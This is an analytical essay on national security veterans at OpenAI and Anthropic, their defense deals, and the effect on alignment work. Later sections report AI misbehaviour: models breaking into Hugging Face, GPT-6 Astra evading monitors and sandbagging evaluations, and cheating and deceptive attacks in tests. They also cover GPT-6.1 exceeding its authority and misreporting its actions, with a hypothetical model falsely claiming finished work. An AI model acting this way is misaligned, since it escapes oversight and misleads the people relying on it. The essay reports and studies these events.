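The Pentagon's interest came earlier still. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, which relays reporting by Wired, says the Defense Department experimented with a version of OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023. If that is right, the ban mostly kept OpenAI from dealing with the military directly, while the military could still get access to its technology.

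OpenAI also wanted to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed this. But Tangermann reported that Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket" prohibition. On either account, OpenAI had at least planned the project before it adopted the rule that allowed it.

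OpenAI left money out of its explanation. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, noted at the time that the narrower rule could let the company into a lucrative defense market. OpenAI had an obvious reason to talk instead about protecting software and preventing suicide among veterans, as Makanju did at Davos that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024).

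These dates fit government demand and commercial ambition much better than they fit Burke's sequence. But OpenAI's turn to defense work was a series of decisions, and most of the hires came in the middle of it. In January 2024 the company allowed some military uses but no weapons. In June 2025 it signed a Pentagon agreement that covered warfighting. It accepted "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, and in July it published principles that do not rule out weapons that pick targets within limits people have set.

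Mulligan, Nakasone and Baker joined before all of the later decisions. So a defender of Burke's conclusion could concede that the hires didn't cause the January 2024 decision, but argue that OpenAI meant to do only a little cyber defense until the former officials turned it into a military contractor.

Some evidence supports this version. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that its Product Policy and National Security teams led a formal review of each proposed national security use. It had developed the framework for these reviews over the previous several months, after Mulligan arrived. Former officials therefore probably helped decide which military projects OpenAI would accept. The examples it gave then were mild, such as logistics, translation and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

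But the Pentagon also changed its terms. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI faced the same demand when it negotiated to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. A lab that employed no former officials would have faced it too. Mulligan and her colleagues had more chance to influence what OpenAI got in return, such as the right to keep running its own safety software.

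### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic also took its first steps before most of its former officials arrived.

| Date | Policy or deal | Former officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic starts preparing for government work | – |
| June 2024 | Exceptions to the usage policy for foreign intelligence analysis | – |
| November 2024 | Partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services | – |
| 2025, month unknown | – | Tarun Chhabra joins |
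| March 2025 | Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through partners | – |
| June 2025 | – | Richard Fontaine joins the trust |
| July 2025 | Pentagon agreement | – |
| August 2025 | – | Advisory council starts |
| By January 2026 | Military terms allow offensive cyber operations | – |
| May 2026 | – | James Baker joins |

The starting date of 2023 comes from Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in which the company says it began that year to arrange the infrastructure, partnerships and security approvals that government customers require. Anthropic gave this account while suing the government, and looking like a long-standing partner helped its case.

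Other evidence supports the early date, though. Poulson reported that Anthropic was working with the CIA by late 2023. The company also needed a facility clearance to support classified projects, and the district court found that the vetting took 18 months. Anthropic had the clearance before Trump's ban in February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024, when Chhabra was still working at the White House.

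In June 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its usage rules into its contracts with selected agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* gives examples of permitted uses, including analyzing foreign intelligence to fight human trafficking, spot covert influence campaigns or warn of military action early enough for diplomacy. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons remained. Anthropic kept the same terms when it partnered with Palantir that November.

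Chhabra can't have made either decision as an Anthropic employee. The advisory council came even later, a month after the Pentagon agreement. OpenAI and Google won similar agreements, although New India Abroad noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a dedicated council of that kind.

Anthropic loosened its rules further once these people were in place. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that the company planned to let the military use Claude in cyber operations with a person involved, where previously it had only analyzed threats. Claude would also be able to make recommendations about foreign intelligence, simulate war games and write training materials. Agencies would get isolated environments for testing future uses.

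By January 2026, according to the district court, the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Chhabra's team may well have helped set these new limits. But Axios' source attributed the change to the industry's models becoming more capable and reliable. The Pentagon was also pressing Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove all its limits.

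OpenAI had Mulligan, Nakasone and Baker by August 2024, but the military came to rely on Anthropic's Claude for classified work first. This suggests that having more former officials did not by itself lead to a faster turn to defense work. Anthropic had help from Palantir, whose staff already knew the agencies and their networks. Knowledge of government may therefore have mattered a great deal to Anthropic, even though much of it came from a partner.

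### What start dates leave out

The one-month gap between OpenAI's policy change and Mulligan's start in February 2024 doesn't prove that the two decisions were separate. Hiring a senior official takes time, so she was probably talking to OpenAI in late 2023, while its ban on military use was still in force. She may have asked how she could build a national security business under that ban, and OpenAI may even have changed the policy partly to make her job possible.

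However, a long recruitment doesn't make Mulligan the cause of the change. According to UCLA Law, she was OpenAI's first head of national security policy and partnerships, which suggests that OpenAI created the job and then looked for someone to fill it. A company that creates such a job has already decided that it wants the work. If the recruiting began in 2023, OpenAI was interested in national security customers by that year.

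Anna Makanju is more likely to have changed the policy, because she already worked at OpenAI at the time. She had worked on European and NATO policy at the Pentagon, handled Russia at the National Security Council and advised Biden when he was vice president, according to Stanford Law School's profile of her. After jobs at SpaceX and Facebook, she joined OpenAI as head of public policy in about 2021.

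Makanju announced OpenAI's Pentagon work in January 2024. Announcing such work was part of her job, and there is no public evidence that she proposed or drafted the new policy. OODA Loop reported that she described the change as part of a broader update to the company's rules.

The ban also lasted for more than two years after she joined, and Will Hurd, the former CIA officer, sat on the board for part of that time. Their presence alone wasn't enough to end it. By 2024, the technology and the Pentagon's interest in it had changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and The Washington Times reported that the Pentagon went on to identify more than 180 possible uses for generative AI. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, still thought most commercial systems weren't mature enough. Makanju may have helped OpenAI respond to this interest faster.

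Michael Sellitto might have played a similar part at Anthropic. Before working on cybersecurity at the NSC from 2015 to 2018, he was an assistant to two deputy secretaries of state, according to SCAI. That background would suit someone writing rules on foreign intelligence and diplomacy. But Anthropic didn't name the people who wrote the June 2024 exceptions, and Sellitto's public biographies don't give the date he joined. He may have led the work, advised on it or arrived after it was finished.

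Start dates also don't show what people did while in government. Chhabra worked at the NSC when Biden signed the October 2024 memorandum that told agencies to find easier ways of working with AI companies. Larson oversaw the creation of the Pentagon's study of generative AI before joining OpenAI. Some of the government demand that drew the labs into defense work therefore came from people the labs later hired, who may have affected the labs more as officials than as employees.

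A lab can also get a former official's advice without hiring them. David Kris advised OpenAI on its July 2026 principles, for example, but a list of its employees would not include him.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other labs help test whether the hires caused the turn, because they also moved toward defense work but with different people. The last column of this table lists only publicly named national security veterans who may have been at the lab before its first step toward defense work.

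| Lab | First step | Date | Veterans possibly there already |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its ban on military use | January 2024 | Anna Makanju |
| Anthropic | Allowed foreign intelligence analysis | June 2024 | Michael Sellitto, if he had joined |
| Meta | Opened its Llama models to US security agencies | November 2024 | None with a known start date |
| Google | Dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons | February 2025 | Probably Connie LaRossa |
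| xAI | Won a Pentagon agreement | July 2025 | None known |

All five labs took these steps within 18 months. None is known to have had more than one former official in a relevant job beforehand, and most of the many former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic joined later.

However, the low numbers are weak evidence. Google and Meta are so large that they almost certainly employed veterans in security or government sales who appear on no public list. Meta's Alicia Romano advised the White House on cyber policy, but it isn't clear when she joined the company. LaRossa handled national security policy at Google before she moved to OpenAI in the second half of 2025, so she was probably there when Google dropped its pledge.

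xAI is the hardest case for the claim that labs need former officials. The Pentagon gave it the same kind of agreement as OpenAI, with the same ceiling, although it had no known recruits of this sort. But xAI had Elon Musk, who worked inside the Trump administration in early 2025 and whose rocket company, SpaceX, was already a major military contractor. Few retired generals could have offered better access. A lab can evidently win Pentagon work without hiring former officials, but xAI tells us little about whether it can do so without connections.

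The Pentagon's equal treatment of the four labs is more informative. OpenAI already had Mulligan, Nakasone and Baker, but its award was no larger than the others. It did get its agreement about a month earlier. Good contacts could plausibly explain that, but it could just as easily be chance.

Google's history is also evidence against the idea that ties to the Pentagon determine what a lab does. The company gave up Project Maven while Eric Schmidt was on its parent company's board, and dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025, years after he left.

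Google's employees had less power by then. Vanessa Moran, who quit in August 2025, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the company's move toward military work had made her "despondent." Nearly 1,000 Google employees signed the 2026 letter opposing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Google still signed an agreement for classified networks that spring.

### Money, competition and demand

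Timing also matters for the explanation based on money. The Bulletin reports that venture capital investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Trump's orders to speed up the military's use of AI also date from 2025. Both came too late to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies in the first half of 2024, though they help explain why the labs kept going.

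Political spending began to grow earlier. The Bulletin studied nine AI companies that either had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that did. Their spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Hiring former officials was evidently only one of several ways companies were trying to influence defense policy.

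The labs' known Pentagon income was tiny at first, so the prospect of future contracts must have mattered more. Competition probably mattered too. According to the district court, Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had "many other vendors to choose from." If one lab had stayed out of defense work, the military would still have bought AI from its rivals.

But these pressures don't determine everything a lab does. The Pentagon wanted Google's help in 2018, but Google withdrew. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted the same terms from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies gave different answers.

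### Anthropic's refusal as a test

Anthropic did not give in to the Pentagon even though it had several former officials in its ranks, which is evidence against the idea that such officials made labs do what the Pentagon wanted. By February 2026, it had Chhabra and Sellitto on its staff, Fontaine on its trust and a former acting defense secretary on its advisory council. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, had been an NSC official under Obama, according to AIChief. She attended the February 24 meeting at which Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, and later gave a sworn declaration in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

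Anthropic refused anyway. That is strong evidence against the idea that former officials bring a lab under the Pentagon's control, but it doesn't show that the officials had no effect. The district court found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and held out over only two. Without people who understood military work, the company might have kept more restrictions, or it might never have been on classified networks.

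OpenAI had similar people on its staff but accepted "all lawful purposes." Sasha Baker and Chhabra had both served on Biden's NSC staff. Something besides the presence of former officials must explain why the two labs answered differently, and the most likely explanation is their leaders. Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders started the company. Amodei also exchanged draft contract language directly with Emil Michael in emails from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026.

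### What would settle it

On the public evidence, the labs would very probably have entered defense work without these hires. Demand and ambition preceded the hires at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and labs with few known recruits of this kind also entered defense work. The former officials more likely affected how quickly the later deals came together and which uses the labs allowed. This judgment is less certain than the first, because it rests mostly on job descriptions and the order of events.

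OpenAI's internal records from 2023 would be the most useful evidence. Dated drafts of the new usage policy would show who first proposed dropping the ban, and hiring records would show when the company approved Mulligan's job. Burke's explanation would look much stronger if Makanju had pressed for the change before DARPA or any other customer asked, and weaker if the request came from the sales or research staff.

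The Pentagon's records of why it chose the four labs in 2025 might also show whether officials gave any weight to the people each lab employed. Successive contract drafts could show who changed the terms. According to The Intercept (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said that the disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" was not in any active contract with OpenAI. If Mulligan or Larson had it removed, that would be direct evidence of a former official changing what a military model will do.

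Testimony could supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's lawsuit has made public the emails between Amodei and Michael, along with sworn accounts from Heck and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public sector business. These cover the end of the relationship in detail, but not the decision in 2024 to begin it. Makanju and Sellitto are the people to ask about that decision. Even Sellitto's start date would help, since it would show whether he could have worked on Anthropic's first exceptions.

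## Do national security veterans help or displace alignment work?

Former officials probably helped the labs reach their later Pentagon agreements faster. Their effect on alignment is harder to trace because alignment work leaves fewer public records than contracts do.

National security veterans could change how much money and computing power alignment gets, what people at the lab mean by "safety," or which models the lab releases. A lab could improve on one and get worse on another, for example by doubling its alignment budget but still releasing a deceptive model because a rival was about to launch.

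### How they could help

A former FBI agent who prevents the theft of a model's weights protects alignment work, even without understanding it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards for the company's most capable models: alignment, which makes harmful behavior less likely; monitoring, which catches it; and security, which limits what a model can reach. The monitors run on OpenAI's own computers, so they don't cover a stolen copy. The thief can then retrain that copy until it stops refusing harmful requests, which can undo years of alignment work.

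Some security measures also protect the lab from its own models. Counterintelligence officers assume that a trusted insider may betray the organization, so they limit what any one person can reach and watch for odd behavior. OpenAI began treating its models similarly after they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It cut risky programs off from the internet and reduced standing access to internal systems. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the model unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

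OpenAI doesn't credit any former official with these changes. An intelligence veteran would find them all familiar, but a good security engineer could have proposed them.

Former officials may also know how to test technologies that could kill a lot of people. In September 2026 OpenAI said developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the eventual goal as a "safety case," an evidence-based argument about a system's risks of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Two members of Anthropic's advisory council have run the agency in charge of America's nuclear weapons, so they presumably know how to reject a weak argument of this kind. But OpenAI admits it can't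 yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those for a reactor, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

A lab can't adequately test for some dangers without the government. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is secret, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk "outside of a classified context," according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. An engineer without a clearance could ask a model for a bomb design but couldn't tell whether the answer was right, and anyone who could tell might not be allowed to say so.

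A 2026 job advertisement for OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* shows more concretely how former officials might help. The government had ordered more national security testing and classified benchmarks for advanced AI, and OpenAI wanted someone in Washington to manage its side of the work. The lead reports to the head of national security policy, the job Sasha Baker held earlier that year, and handles relations with the agencies, including working out what a test will cover, who gets access and how to share the findings. OpenAI favors candidates with a top-secret clearance, but it wants expertise in cyber operations or testing and warns that this is "not a generalist national security role." The salary is $252,000 to $342,000 plus equity.

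Technical staff in OpenAI's Safety Systems and Security teams will "often own" the design of the tests and the interpretation of the results. This division of labor is sensible because a former official can get the lab access to classified expertise, while researchers decide what the results mean. The findings are supposed to influence OpenAI's safeguards, research priorities and decisions about whether a model is ready, so a classified test could in principle delay a release.

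But a test like this mainly measures how much a model could help an attacker. A model can obey its users or deceive them regardless of how well it hacks, and a lab needs alignment researchers to find out which it does.

Former officials can also get the attention of people in government who would ignore a machine learning researcher. James Baker of Anthropic worries about AI systems that improve themselves faster than their creators expect, and a Pentagon strategist may take that more seriously from a former colleague. OpenAI tried to combine the two kinds of expertise in June 2026, when its national security policy team advertised for a senior adviser on subjects including autonomous agents and AI that automates AI research. *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026) lists credibility among AI safety researchers as a core requirement and national security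 experience as only a plus. A team that wanted to push alignment aside probably wouldn't recruit this way, although it might want someone safety researchers respect to improve its reputation.

### How they could displace it

Executives have limited time. If they spend much of it on Chinese espionage, they may start to think a model is safe once nobody can steal it.

A sense of being in a race can also shorten testing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The rule applies to any rival, American or Chinese, but someone who thinks losing to China would be a catastrophe would find it easier to invoke. It could also lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards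 just after a competitor had made the world more dangerous. However, commercial rivalry would give even a lab with no former officials enough reason to write such a rule.

Secrecy is a bigger worry, because alignment researchers learn from failures that others publish. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. Because OpenAI published this, outside researchers can work on the problem. If the same weakness had appeared only on a classified network, most of the people who might fix it would not know about it.

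OpenAI published that finding while it employed many former officials, so they evidently haven't stopped it from admitting failures. But it isn't always so open. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside groups assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. A security team that fears leaks has a reason to want such restrictions, but so do lawyers and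 product managers.

Alignment researchers who object to military work may also leave. The resignation most clearly tied to OpenAI's Pentagon deal was Caitlin Kalinowski's, but she was a robotics engineer. The alignment researchers who spoke publicly disagreed about the deal. Leo Gao attacked it, while Boaz Barak helped explain it to worried colleagues. The public record doesn't show large numbers of alignment staff leaving over defense work, though some may have left quietly.

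### May and June 2024

The timing of events at OpenAI in 2024 looks most like displacement. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June.

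The order of events counts against the idea that OpenAI replaced its alignment researchers with a general. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) recounts that Altman dismantled the company's original safety team weeks before he announced the new Safety and Security Committee. Nakasone joined only after that announcement. He may have been talking to OpenAI in May, since companies don't usually choose a director in a few days, but there is no public evidence that anyone asked him about Superalignment.

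Roth noted in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that several important researchers had raised concerns about safety and security decisions when they left OpenAI that month. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products." He wanted OpenAI to spend more effort on both security and alignment, so he evidently thought that the rush to release products was hurting both, not that one had crowded out the other.

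The departures may even have made Nakasone more attractive to OpenAI, because a company that has just lost its best-known safety researchers needs to reassure people, and a respected general can help. If so, the end of Superalignment contributed to his appointment rather than resulting from it.

Alignment staff also had seats on the committee he joined. OpenAI announced that the committee's original members included John Schulman, the head of alignment science; Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness; and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems. The employees left that September, and Zico Kolter was then the only AI safety researcher on the committee until Paul Christiano joined two years later. The committee lost expertise, but the loss came from a decision to separate the overseers from the people they oversaw.

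### Money, staff and computing power

To show that former officials took resources from alignment, someone would need OpenAI's alignment budget, its number of alignment researchers and their share of its computing power, for several years before and after the hires. OpenAI doesn't regularly publish these figures.

The salaries of national security veterans are unlikely to displace alignment work. If each of OpenAI's 22 counterintelligence hires in 2026 earned $500,000, the top of the usual range, together they would cost $11 million a year, or about 0.02% of the company's annualized revenue.

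Computing power is scarcer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. This is separate from the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI promised Superalignment for research. The new monitoring still uses a lot of computing power, much of it to catch misaligned behavior.

Security work has directly delayed alignment research at least once. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused many research programs, including some safety and alignment projects, until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said it was moving the safety and alignment projects first. An escape by OpenAI's own models led to the pause, and there is no sign that a former official demanded it.

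The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the team still existed. Even if the team was disbanded, that would be weak evidence that national security had displaced other safety work. Preparedness studied dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which former officials know best, so they would have had more reason to protect the team than to close it.

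Former officials probably haven't taken much money or many staff away from alignment work, based on the available evidence. Their effect on its access to computing power and executives' attention is unknown, and attention may matter most.

### What "safety" means

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. National security officials have worked on the first two for decades. Loss of control is the closest to what alignment researchers study, and it still has its own category.

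OpenAI has measurable thresholds for cyberattacks but describes most of its thresholds for loss of control as "exploratory." Researchers can count how often a model's attacks on a computer succeed, but nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a model would resist being shut down. This difference is a simpler explanation for the emphasis on cyberattacks than pressure from former officials, though they might have pushed for it.

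In 2026, concern about cyberattacks led OpenAI to do more alignment work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reasoned that such a model could do severe harm if a criminal used it or if it attacked something on its own, and the second danger is an alignment problem.

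It therefore designed a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Models got some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the simulations, while Astra tried it in none.

A government test later that month was more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, Jackson reports. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. Astra had passed OpenAI's own test for a repeat of the company's last disaster, but the institute's results suggest that the improvement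 didn't extend to every kind of attack. They also show that government testers can uncover misalignment as well as foreign threats.

OpenAI has come to treat cyber risk as a larger part of safety, and former officials may well have encouraged that change. Nakasone had at least one formal opportunity to do so, because OpenAI presents major changes to the framework to his committee. But any lab would have had to address cyber risk as its models got better at hacking. So far, the change seems to have given alignment researchers a stronger argument for their work, because a deceptive model is much more dangerous if it can also break into a hospital's computers.

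The danger is that OpenAI could start to care about misalignment only when it might lead to a cyberattack, and give less attention to a model that misleads users about ordinary work. The company's next big decision suggests that this hadn't happened yet.

### Who stopped GPT-6.1?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do, and the other whether it reported its actions honestly. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

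These are alignment failures in the strict sense. Acting on them also risked driving away customers. The announcement came the day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

It is less clear who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top executives accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives and can halt a release itself. Jackson attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company and doesn't mention the committee. Jain explained the decision publicly, but someone else may have made it.

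The executives may have withdrawn the model before the committee had anything to approve, or the committee may have asked for the delay or signalled that it would. Even if the committee took part, Nakasone's role would be uncertain, because Kolter and Christiano know far more about the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. The decision is good evidence that alignment results can stop a launch at a lab with many former officials, but not that any of those officials helped.

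It also wasn't OpenAI's only delay that year.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | To gather more evidence of alignment and test its safeguards |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
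| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra after a delay | It judged the safeguards strong enough |
| September 28 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority |

OpenAI probably would not have done all this if fear of losing a race controlled its releases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. So OpenAI held back while its closest American rival was still moving ahead and both companies were preparing to go public.

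OpenAI has hired more former officials, but there is no public evidence that they made its release decisions either safer or more reckless. Any added caution can't be credited to them on the basis of their hiring alone, because OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company, which would make almost any board more cautious. Nakasone is the official most likely to have had an effect, since he sits on the committee that oversees release decisions, but its discussions are confidential.

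### Alignment researchers on classified networks

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had at first held off on a classified contract because its safeguards weren't ready. When it signed one, it promised that safety and alignment researchers with clearances would be "in the loop." This promise is the most direct link between its alignment work and its military work, and the former officials who run its government business would have to help carry it out.

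The promise is vague. In announcing it, OpenAI didn't say how many researchers there would be, which records they could read or whether they could stop a task. The only duty it mentioned was to "help improve systems over time," which sounds more like studying past problems than approving requests. A researcher who noticed a problem the company's classifiers had missed would probably have to persuade colleagues to adjust the classifiers or retrain the model.

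Suppose an analyst asks a model to search a thousand intercepted messages for signs of an attack. The model stops after 600 and reports that it has read them all. No one has broken the contract, and a classifier for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons would have nothing to flag, but the analyst may miss a warning in message 700. This kind of dishonesty contributed to the failure of GPT-6.1. To catch it, someone would have to compare the model's report with a log of its actions.

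OpenAI may not be able to see that log, since its July 2026 principles leave oversight of high-risk uses mainly to government officials. OpenAI suggested that audit logs, misuse classifiers or other AI tools could help those officials, and wrote that it shouldn't deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use. But government inspectors are mostly trained to notice when people break the rules, and may not recognize when a model is hiding its reasoning, especially since Astra has become better at that.

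Even a cleared researcher who found a serious problem might struggle to report it, because most colleagues at OpenAI, and any committee member without a clearance, couldn't look at the evidence. A former official could be very useful to alignment here. If Nakasone still has his clearance and the Pentagon agrees that he needs to know, he might be able to hear the details and press for a fix or a halt.

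The Pentagon also planned to set up a working group with leaders from the frontier labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operations staff. The group could let labs warn each other about failures they can't discuss in public, though OpenAI said its main purpose was to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Any intervention by OpenAI's cleared researchers would probably be secret, so outsiders can't learn much from the lack of public reports. OpenAI could still publish how many of these researchers it has, whether they can see the models' logs and how often they have stopped a task, without revealing what the military was doing.
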